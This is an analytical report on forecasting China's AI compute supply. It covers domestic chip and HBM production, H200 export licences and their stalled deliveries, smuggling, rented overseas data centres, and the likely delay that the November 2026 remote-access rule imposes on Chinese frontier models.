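The Horinger site grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI thinks the chips there now are 910Bs and 910Cs, the models most likely to contain TSMC dies and Korean memory, although the Hindustan Times reports that Huawei has installed many of its latest chips there. The building that Epoch AI expects to hold 950s won't open until 2028, so the site's growth so far isn't evidence that SMIC and CXMT can supply a large data centre.

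### Forecasts of a faster ramp

Several financial analysts sound much more optimistic about Chinese chips. The bank UBS, cited in the Hindustan Times, thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%.

These forecasts don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's, because market share depends on both how many chips China makes and how many foreign chips it buys. If Chinese companies made 1 million H100e in 2028 and Beijing allowed imports of only 100,000, the domestic share would be 91%. The same 1 million could also be 1% of Nvidia's production. To convert a market share into compute, forecasters need a separate estimate of the market's size, and when supply is short, they have to use the production formula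 again to make that estimate.

Real differences in output depend on usable HBM, which is the number of wafers CXMT assigns to HBM multiplied by the yield. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* supports the case for a faster increase. It reports that CXMT has started trial production, that chip designers including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon are testing its samples, and that mass production could follow in 2027. Sceptics can point out that the yield is 20% to 30% and that customers are still evaluating samples. Yields often improve with practice, so the current figure is a poor guide to 2028, but nobody outside the company can say how fast it will rise.

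Epoch AI also considers a much faster ramp, in which China's wafer capacity for HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. This would add enormously to China's stock, but it is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. In another scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as domestic suppliers provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, and produces 11 million H100e. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. SMIC would also have to supply dies for about twelve times as much compute as Huawei produces now, so a shortage of dies would probably limit production well before it reached that level.

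A comparison of Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM with Nvidia's shows why more memory can't close the gap:

- 2026: 73 times as much usable memory × 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 200 times the output
- 2028: 11 times as much usable memory × 9 times as much compute per gigabyte ≈ 100 times the output

If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, Nvidia would still produce nine times as much compute. The disagreement about memory therefore matters much more for China's compute stock, where it can change estimated annual output several-fold, than for whether Huawei catches Nvidia this decade. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

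### Dates for chip independence

The AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese chip production in the early 2030s if enforcement of export controls is mediocre, and in the late 2030s if enforcement is strict and the United States also extends the controls to key equipment and components. The project gives no calculation for either date, though it stresses that ASML's machines are difficult to replace. Epoch AI likewise doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

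In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents (H100e) without extreme ultraviolet lithography. That is about three to four times all the compute that the Institute for Progress thought China could access in October 2026. Production on that scale would fit the project's earlier date for significant production, even if China still depended on foreign tools.

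Huawei is also trying to get around the lithography limit by stacking two layers of processor circuits, which it plans to first do in an Ascend chip in 2030. Both layers have to work, so at the 12% yield in the earlier example, only about 1% of stacks made from untested 800-square-millimetre dies would be usable. Epoch AI finds that export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, but do cover some of the tools for making the vertical connections between them. Strict enforcement of the equipment controls could therefore slow stacking as well as conventional production, leaving aside any extra Chinese investment it provoked.

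## Legal sales, country caps and where withheld chips go

A forecaster can treat an export licence as a positive supply shock because it adds to legal imports in the accounting identity for China's compute. The main example is Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100e. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and analysts began to expect hundreds of thousands of chips to ship. By November 2026 only tens of thousands were known to have reached the mainland, mostly because Beijing would not let the rest in.

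### What the licences allowed

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions of the January 2026 rule. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, a third party had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen their own customers. Chips that passed through the United States on the way also faced a 25% tariff.

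Analysts disagreed about how many chips the 50% limit allowed. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates a cap of about 890,000, based on American sales of a little under 2 million H200s and comparable AMD MI325Xs in 2025. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, says the rule could allow as many as 2 million, which would require American sales of 4 million.

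The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and the export control agency approved more than 879,000. Since the rule covers only chips below 1.33 H100e, the approvals amount to roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e. China's factories will produce around 1.1 million H100e in 2026, so delivering every approved chip would have brought the year's supply from these two sources to about twice domestic production alone.

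China's net gain would have been smaller if some of the licensed chips had only replaced ones that buyers would otherwise have smuggled or rented.

### Forecasts of what the sales would do

Just before the decision, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, by comparing the AI compute that the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026. The ratio depends partly on number formats. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise, while the older Hopper chips, including the H200, need at least 8 bits. AI companies were just starting to use 4-bit arithmetic, so the realistic ratio lies between the two columns.

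| US compute from 2026 production, as a multiple of China's | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, lower Chinese demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 exports, higher Chinese demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

(Their summary gives the lowest ratio as 1.2.)

The drop from 21 to 4.0 overstates the effect of the exports, because the scenarios with exports include some smuggled Blackwells and the first row includes none. Projections from Epoch AI's estimates put smuggling in 2026 at 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e, about as much as Chinese factories will make. Adding that to the first row would lower the 8-bit ratio from 21 to between 10 and 13, even with no legal sales.

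Khan and colleagues also assumed that Chinese companies would want H200s, even though an H200 cluster for training costs about 50% more than an equally powerful Blackwell cluster. They allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies to help cover the difference, but Beijing restricted purchases instead.

IAPS estimates that exports at the full cap of 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 360,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimated that China already owned far more than that, 1.8 million H100e, so the baseline is probably a year's new supply. Even so, it is low compared with 1.1 million H100e of domestic production, to which the same chips would add about 80%.

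The think tank also calculates that 280,000 H200s would have put a single lab, DeepSeek, level with Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre, as of March 2026. That is almost a third of all the chips allowed under the cap. Epoch AI's figures imply that by August Colossus 2 had around 1.2 million H100e, over four times the compute of those 280,000 H200s.

IAPS adds that 100,000 H200s could theoretically serve more than 800 million users a month, or about 8,000 users per chip. ChinaTalk's demand estimate put the figure at about 300,000 casual users per H100e. Such a large gap must come mainly from different assumptions about how much each person uses the model, so user counts are a poor measure of a shipment's size.

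### Setting sales by a compute ratio

Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the administration wants to sell chips and ask how it could limit the damage. They put the current American advantage at roughly 10 to 1, with a likely range of 9 to 12. This ratio is lower than the range of 21 to 49 for a single year's production because it compares each country's whole stock.

They propose that the government aim for a ratio of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1 and approve only chips that match the best China can make in commercial quantities. They also describe a stricter proposal from Representative John Moolenaar, who would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1.

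A target ratio turns into a quota as follows:

Allowed exports = (US stock ÷ target ratio) − China's stock without the exports

Suppose the United States has 18 million H100e and the target ratio is 8 to 1, so China may have 2.25 million. If China already has 1.5 million (a starting ratio of 12 to 1), the quota is 750,000 chips like the H200. If it has 2 million (9 to 1), the quota is 250,000. Moolenaar's rule would allow 300,000 in the first case and none in the second.

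A difference of 500,000 H100e in China's stock can therefore triple the quota or eliminate it. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is more than twice as wide. Phillips-Robins and Tan recognise the problem and warn against estimating the stock only once a year, because one error would then affect a year's worth of orders. They suggest deciding in advance whether selling too much or too little is worse, and setting the ratio accordingly. That seems right, but the quota would then depend about as much on the government's tolerance for risk as on any count of chips.

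### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip. The forecast excludes rented compute and can now be checked against most of a year's events.

One B300 is about 2.5 H100e, based on the 8-bit speeds that Khan and colleagues give. That makes his central forecast about 800,000 H100e and his interval about 375,000 to 1.5 million.

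| Source | Share of forecast | H100e, converted | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | about 60% | 480,000 | Tens of thousands reported by November |
| Huawei chips made in China | about 25% | 200,000 | About 880,000 (Epoch AI) |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | about 15% | 120,000 | 480,000 smuggled in 2025 alone (Epoch AI) |
| **Total** | | **800,000** | |

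For months, legal H200 shipments to China were close to zero. By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but none had received a chip, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

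The first sizeable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. Every purchase needed separate approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" means three to eight, China received 30,000 to 80,000 chips this way, or 6% to 17% of what Grunewald expected from legal imports.

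His total may still fall within the interval. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, Huawei's output alone exceeds his central forecast for all sources. Adding smuggling at its 2025 level and the few H200s that arrived gives about 1.4 million H100e, just under the top of the interval. Counting a B300 at its 4-bit speed, which makes it 3.8 H100e, also raises his central forecast to 1.2 million.

So the forecast could be scored as a success on the total even though it was far too high on the largest source and too low on the others. Forecasters should publish and check the estimate for each source separately, because a policy usually affects only one. Someone who used this forecast to estimate the effect of revoking the H200 licences would have expected China to lose more than half its new compute, when it would have lost very little.

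### The position in November 2026

Nvidia has now stopped the sales itself. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Figures in HK01's *NVIDIA首批H200晶片明年2月交付中國廠商 總值或高達140億元* (2025) imply a price of about $25,000 per H200, so the revenue would correspond to about 96,000 chips. That is an upper estimate of the quarter's H200 deliveries to the mainland, since the revenue includes other Hopper products and some of the chips may have ended up elsewhere.

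Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. At the same price they would be worth $15 billion, so most of them can't have been part of the $2.4 billion. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which suggests much of the stockpile had not yet been sold.

A forecaster should leave these chips out of China's usable compute for now. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allotted chips outside the mainland, but Hong Kong doesn't have enough data-centre capacity to run them. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts. Tom's Hardware puts the total capacity of the city's 47 data centres at about 581 megawatts.

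The stockpile creates an unusual upside risk. If Beijing approved the imports, China could add 600,000 H100e as fast as it could install the servers, equal to a third of ChinaTalk's April estimate of Chinese-owned compute.

Official US records don't establish how many chips arrived in China. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) puts the number of approved chips at 879,868 and says the records list the orders as not shipped. But the tables date from 11 May, three months before the first reported deliveries, according to *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026).

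### Two governments control one flow

A simple model of legal imports takes the smallest of several limits:

Legal imports = the smallest of (what buyers order, what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits, what the seller ships)

In 2026 companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the US government licensed 880,000. The Chinese government was considering letting in fewer than 200,000, according to a July report in The Information that CNA cites, and seems to have let in well under half of that number by November. Because China's limit was so low, doubling the number of US licences would have added nothing to its stock of chips.

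Chinese companies did want the chips. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, around three times its price a year earlier. Officials wanted the companies to keep foreign chips for training and use Chinese ones to run their models.

A forecaster can model each government's choice as a yes-or-no decision. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Washington keeps licensing 900,000 chips a year, and a 20% chance that Beijing admits them if it does. Expected imports are 0.5 × 0.2 × 900,000 = 90,000 chips a year, but in this model China has a 10% chance of importing 900,000 and a 90% chance of importing none. A simulation should therefore sample the two decisions and keep both outcomes instead of using the average. It should also allow the decisions to be correlated, because a trade deal between the two presidents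 could lead both governments to approve the sales at once.

Some legal sales don't need a licence. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. If each card is just under the 4,800 TPP threshold, or 0.3 H100e, 3 million of them would provide up to 0.9 million H100e, as much compute as 900,000 H200s. The orders may not all be delivered, as with the H200, but a model of legal imports that includes only licensed chips could leave out the larger source of compute.

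### Where a withheld chip goes

Blocking a chip sale to China can also increase other countries' compute. If chip factories are already running at full capacity, the chip goes to another buyer. If output responds to demand, the factories make fewer chips and other buyers get the same number they would have had anyway.

Suppose the United States has 18 million H100e and China would have 3 million, including 1 million from a sale that Washington then blocks.

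| Million H100e | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale goes ahead | 18 | 3 | 6.0 to 1 | 15 |
| Sale blocked, world output fixed, US buyers take the chips | 19 | 2 | 9.5 to 1 | 17 |
| Sale blocked, output falls by the same amount | 18 | 2 | 9.0 to 1 | 16 |

Reallocation doubles the effect on the difference between the two stocks but hardly changes the ratio, because a million chips is a third of China's stock and only an eighteenth of America's. Most estimates of the compute lag use the ratio, so whether output is fixed or flexible affects them little until sales are very large.

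In the aggressive export scenarios, China imports enough compute that the source of the chips affects the ratio of American to Chinese compute. The 8-bit ratio starts at 21 to 1. If China imports 8.6 times as much compute as it produces, the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1 if all the imports come out of American purchases, or to 2.2 to 1 if factories produce them in addition to what American buyers receive.

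If H200 sales to China are blocked with enough notice, Nvidia could make Blackwells for American buyers instead. Khan and colleagues explain that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, packaging and processor capacity, and that a wafer of Blackwells provides more compute. The American gain in compute would therefore exceed China's loss. Nvidia can't make this switch for the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which have already used the factory capacity and aren't yet providing compute to anyone.

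The January rule was meant to keep exports from taking supply away from American buyers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes the requirement that exports not reduce the production capacity available to US customers. Nvidia also said in December 2025 that licensed sales to China would not affect its supply to other customers, HK01 reported.

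Its later statements suggest the opposite. Kress said that the November 2026 rule on remote access would not reduce revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of demand for its advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies had forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion. If other customers are waiting to buy all the chips that would have served Chinese demand, then serving that demand must have left fewer chips for them. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make both statements, the first to win licences and the second to reassure investors, so neither is strong evidence.

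Over a year or so, fixed output is the better assumption. Dean expected memory and packaging to limit production through 2027, and such a limit would produce a backlog. Over several years manufacturers can build new factories, though losing a large market would give them less reason to. A model that runs to 2030 should therefore start near the fixed case and move towards the flexible one. It also needs an assumption about who buys the chip instead. If the chip goes to Europe, the ratio is 9 to 1 even with fixed output. If it goes to a data centre that rents to Chinese companies, China gets back much of what it lost.

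### The caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted most other countries too. It exempted 18 close allies from the limits and kept China and other arms-embargoed countries shut out. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, got a national allocation of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Analysts divided this by the performance of one H100:

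790 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100e

Newer chips would have used up a country's allocation faster, so the cap that news reports commonly described as 50,000 chips would have allowed only about 20,000 B200s, or about 8,000 of the R200s that Dean projects for 2027.

Exceptions also raised the effective limit above 50,000 H100e in some countries. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year, did not count towards the cap. A company that met the government's security conditions could get its own allocation in a country, rising to about 5.06 billion TPP, or 320,000 H100e, by the end of 2027. Because one such company could multiply a country's limit several times over, a forecaster had to guess how many would qualify.

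A forecaster calculates the supply shock from a cap by subtracting the cap from what the country would otherwise have bought. A country that planned to buy 30,000 H100e loses nothing, while one that planned to buy 500,000 loses 450,000 unless it can use the exceptions. Dean projects world production of 96 million H100e over the three years, so each country's basic allocation was about 0.05% of the total. Megaspeed alone imported more than twice that allocation.

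With world output fixed, the chips that the capped countries could not buy would have gone largely to the United States and the exempt allies. Analysts who treated the caps as certain would have raised their forecasts of American compute because of a rule that the government dropped before it restricted any shipments.

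## Rented compute and the remote access rule of November 2026

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, customs data show an import into Malaysia, and counts of chips by owner list them under the cloud company that bought them. Only the rental contract names the user, and companies seldom publish those contracts.

The export controls encouraged this trade. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as Washington restricted sales to China more tightly. Operators built data centres there and sold the computing power to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved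 much of the capacity for five to seven years. Contracts that long suggest that, without a new rule, Chinese customers would have kept using much of this capacity into the 2030s.

### How analysts find rented chips

The search usually starts with Epoch AI estimating a data centre's computing capacity, as it did for Huawei's site in Horinger. ChinaTalk then looks for signs of who the tenants are. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam.

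DayOne doesn't name its main customer, but 69% of its revenue comes from a technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A tenant's share of revenue is only a rough guide to its share of the chips, since one tenant may pay just for floor space and electricity while another also pays for the hardware.

Press reports of contracts fill in some of the missing numbers, but a signed lease doesn't guarantee that the compute will be used. Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years. Oracle cancelled the deal in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns, so a forecaster who had already counted the lease as capacity would have had to remove it.

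ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were used. Chinese labs can only rent or smuggle Blackwells, so this is evidence that they use restricted chips. It doesn't show how many they use, or whether the labs rented or smuggled them.

The estimates vary widely because so much has to be inferred. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts the compute that American labs rent and estimates how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using. It gives an upper bound of about 9 million H100e and a lower bound of 670,000, and describes the lower bound as more likely if press reports are accurate. The upper bound is about twice the Institute for Progress's October estimate of all the compute China can access, so it is better read as a limit on what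 providers could rent out than as a plausible value.

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's rented compute rose from just over 1 million H100e in April to about 1.2 million in November. The rented share of China's compute still fell from more than a third to about a fifth, because ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's total roughly doubled.

The rented share is higher for frontier training, where ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use. Such training requires large clusters of connected chips, and rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Readers can estimate the totals from the two shares and the 1.2 million, assuming that nearly all rented chips are in large clusters.

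| Million H100e, November 2026 | All compute | Usable for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Inside China | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **3.6** |
| Rented share | a fifth | a third |

The Institute for Progress also estimates rented capacity at about 1 million H100e, but it puts compute inside China at only 3.6 million. The two groups differ by more than a million on compute inside China but nearly agree on rented capacity, which is the hardest number to observe. On ChinaTalk's figures, about half the compute inside China is unsuitable for frontier training, so a forecast of China's next large models should use the one-third share. A forecast of how many users China can serve should use the one-fifth share.

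The construction data suggest that ChinaTalk's central estimate for April was too high. Tracked sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If all of that served Chinese tenants and the sites grew steadily, the rented pool would have been around 750,000 H100e in April. That is a quarter below ChinaTalk's central estimate, though within its range. ChinaTalk calls its November numbers illustrative.

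### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue it. The disagreement matters for forecasts because the bureau, which didn't write the rule, will decide who gets a licence.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other restricted places, access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review converts the threshold to 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence. An operator can't get under it by dividing the chips between sites, because the rule counts the combined computing power of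 data centres that share work over a network. Chinese companies would need about 1,600 separate arrangements just below the threshold to replace 1.2 million H100e.

AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, notes that the rule's text does not specify whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, they exceed the threshold together but not separately.

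Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), if a data centre won't or can't provide this information, the bureau will presume the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company.

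Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. AnJie Broad says they must hold it by 17 February 2027 and that a pending application isn't enough. The bureau repeated the date in guidance on 1 December and said it would review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Forecasters can therefore date the start of the shock fairly well, but they have little basis for estimating the approval rate because the bureau hasn't said what it will consider.

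Other parts of the rule affect the size of the shock:

- Recommender systems. Data centres don't need a licence for compute they provide only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.
- Five countries. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever will use them. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly, but they still need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.
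- Foundries. Factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls.
- American data centres. The rule doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent them there. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this.

The foundry change affects chips made abroad, which are a different line of the accounting identity. It could be significant, but ChinaTalk leaves it out of its estimate of the rule's effect. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the 2026 supply of Chinese AI chips at up to 3.5 million, about 1 million of them made overseas. Those million chips would amount to 150,000 H100e if they were as weak as the average chip from Alibaba's T-Head, or 500,000 if they matched Huawei's Ascend 950. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and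 Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

The bureau claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence when Chinese companies used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. But its earlier advice exempted cloud services, and it supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether the bureau has the authority for every part of the new rule. A forecast to 2028 should allow some chance that a court or a later administration removes the restriction.

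### ChinaTalk's delay model

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay. If the rule pushes the date when China reaches a given level of compute from March to June, the delay is three months. The model counts chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad. The legal threshold is about 760 H100s, so a Chinese company that moved its work to smaller clusters would keep some compute, but the model would not count it.

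The result depends mainly on effective reach, the percentage of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops. ChinaTalk bases this on the rule's legal scope, the licence approval rate and leakage. A simple way to combine them is:

Effective reach = share within the rule's scope × share refused a licence × share that doesn't leak

Every additional 10 percentage points of reach delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The table applies this to four invented cases, using 1.1 months per 10 points.

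| Invented case | In scope | Refused | Doesn't leak | Effective reach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 9 months |
| Moderate enforcement | 95% | 80% | 70% | 53% | 6 months |
| Broad recommender exemption | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% | 3 months |
| Generous licensing | 95% | 40% | 70% | 27% | 3 months |

The title of ChinaTalk's article attributes six months to the rule, which at this rate corresponds to a reach of 50% to 60%. The rule would have to stop most, but not all, of the rented compute within its scope.

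ChinaTalk finds that the rule's legal scope covers nearly all the rented frontier compute that analysts can see. The main threat to that coverage is the exemption for recommender systems. ByteDance uses these systems to choose videos for its users, but it also trains large generative models, and an inspector can't tell from outside a building which kind of work the chips are doing. If ByteDance is DayOne's largest customer, a generous reading of the exemption could exempt much of the Johor capacity. McGuire, who projected Huawei's output, has warned that such a reading would create an enormous loophole.

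The approval rate is harder to judge because the bureau's record is mixed. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the bureau returned every application without acting on it. But it approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell directly to China. Political pressure could also affect the rate. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain, in part because President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive a week after the rule came out.

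Leakage here means compute that Chinese companies keep using through intermediaries after the rule should have stopped them. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in the smuggling estimates, which was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge in Malaysia. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese firms are also looking for American and European capacity through local companies with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that this is risky and that clusters large enough for training will be hard to find.

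Reach explains about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. The rest has to come from the other inputs, which determine how much compute China would have with and without the rule. A rough check shows how much they matter. If China's frontier compute grows at a steady rate:

Delay in years = log(compute without the rule ÷ compute with it) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If the rule stopped all rented compute, a third of the frontier total, China's frontier compute without the rule would be 1.5 times its compute with it. At growth of 2.25-fold a year, the rate Dean uses for the world's stock, China would make up the loss in six months. But ChinaTalk's result of a little over a month for every 10 points of reach implies more than ten months at full reach. In its model, therefore, China's compute must grow more slowly, at around 1.6-fold a year, or rented compute must rise to about half of the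 frontier total by 2028 without the rule, or some of both.

The same six-month estimate can come from a rule that stops all rentals while China's compute grows fast, or from one that stops about half while it grows slowly. The estimate can be used in another model only if the growth rates match. Other forecasts don't settle which combination is more realistic. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected overseas leasing by China's largest technology companies to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, with compute growing faster than power as chips become more efficient. The Institute for Progress expected China's rented compute to nearly triple by 2027.

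The counterfactual must also include restrictions that predate the rule. Nvidia had already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The company gave these instructions verbally, hasn't confirmed them, and applied them only to new leases. The quota would cap Chinese customers' share at 49%, just under the 50% mark in the bureau's reading of the 2023 rule.

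So rentals would probably have grown more slowly than before even without the November rule, and Oracle had cancelled the Tencent lease before the rule came out. Forecasters who assume that Chinese rentals would otherwise have grown freely until 2028 attribute to the rule reductions that Nvidia and Oracle had already begun. Both companies may have acted because they expected tighter rules, in which case the policy did cause some of those reductions. A forecaster estimating the overall effect of American pressure can add the earlier reductions to the rule's own effect, but the effect of the rule alone is smaller.

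### Early reports from Chinese labs

Within two weeks of the rule taking effect, people familiar with two Chinese AI companies described delays to the companies' next flagship models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person said the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

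Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On that schedule its next model, K4, would arrive in January 2027, but the person who spoke about the company now expects it around the middle of 2027, a delay of about half a year. The similarity to ChinaTalk's headline figure is a coincidence, since that figure is for the whole country's compute at the end of 2028.

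Moonshot is also a poor proxy for China as a whole, because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. A shortage that doubled Moonshot's release interval could have almost no effect on DeepSeek, which is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips.

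The timing is a bigger problem for using these reports as a test. Existing providers have until February to get a licence, so the rule had probably taken away very little compute when GLM-5.5 missed its November date. The Business Times report attributes that delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, the use of a stronger model's answers to train another model. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that those safeguards would affect Chinese labs sooner, while the compute restrictions would matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models.

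Some effects began immediately, mostly on capacity that Chinese companies were not yet using. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and bankers began to reconsider a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the rule's list. These reports suggest that the rule will limit growth in rented compute, but they don't give the total H100e that Chinese companies have lost.

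The claims about future models are also conditional and come from anonymous sources. Moonshot's year-long interval assumes it loses all its overseas access, but the company is looking for capacity in Europe and the bureau may grant some licences. Before the rule, Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwells in Europe to run models rather than train them. People close to a lab that is behind schedule may prefer to blame American policy over problems with the model. A late release in 2027 would be a weak test of the delay model unless other evidence showed how much compute the lab had lost.

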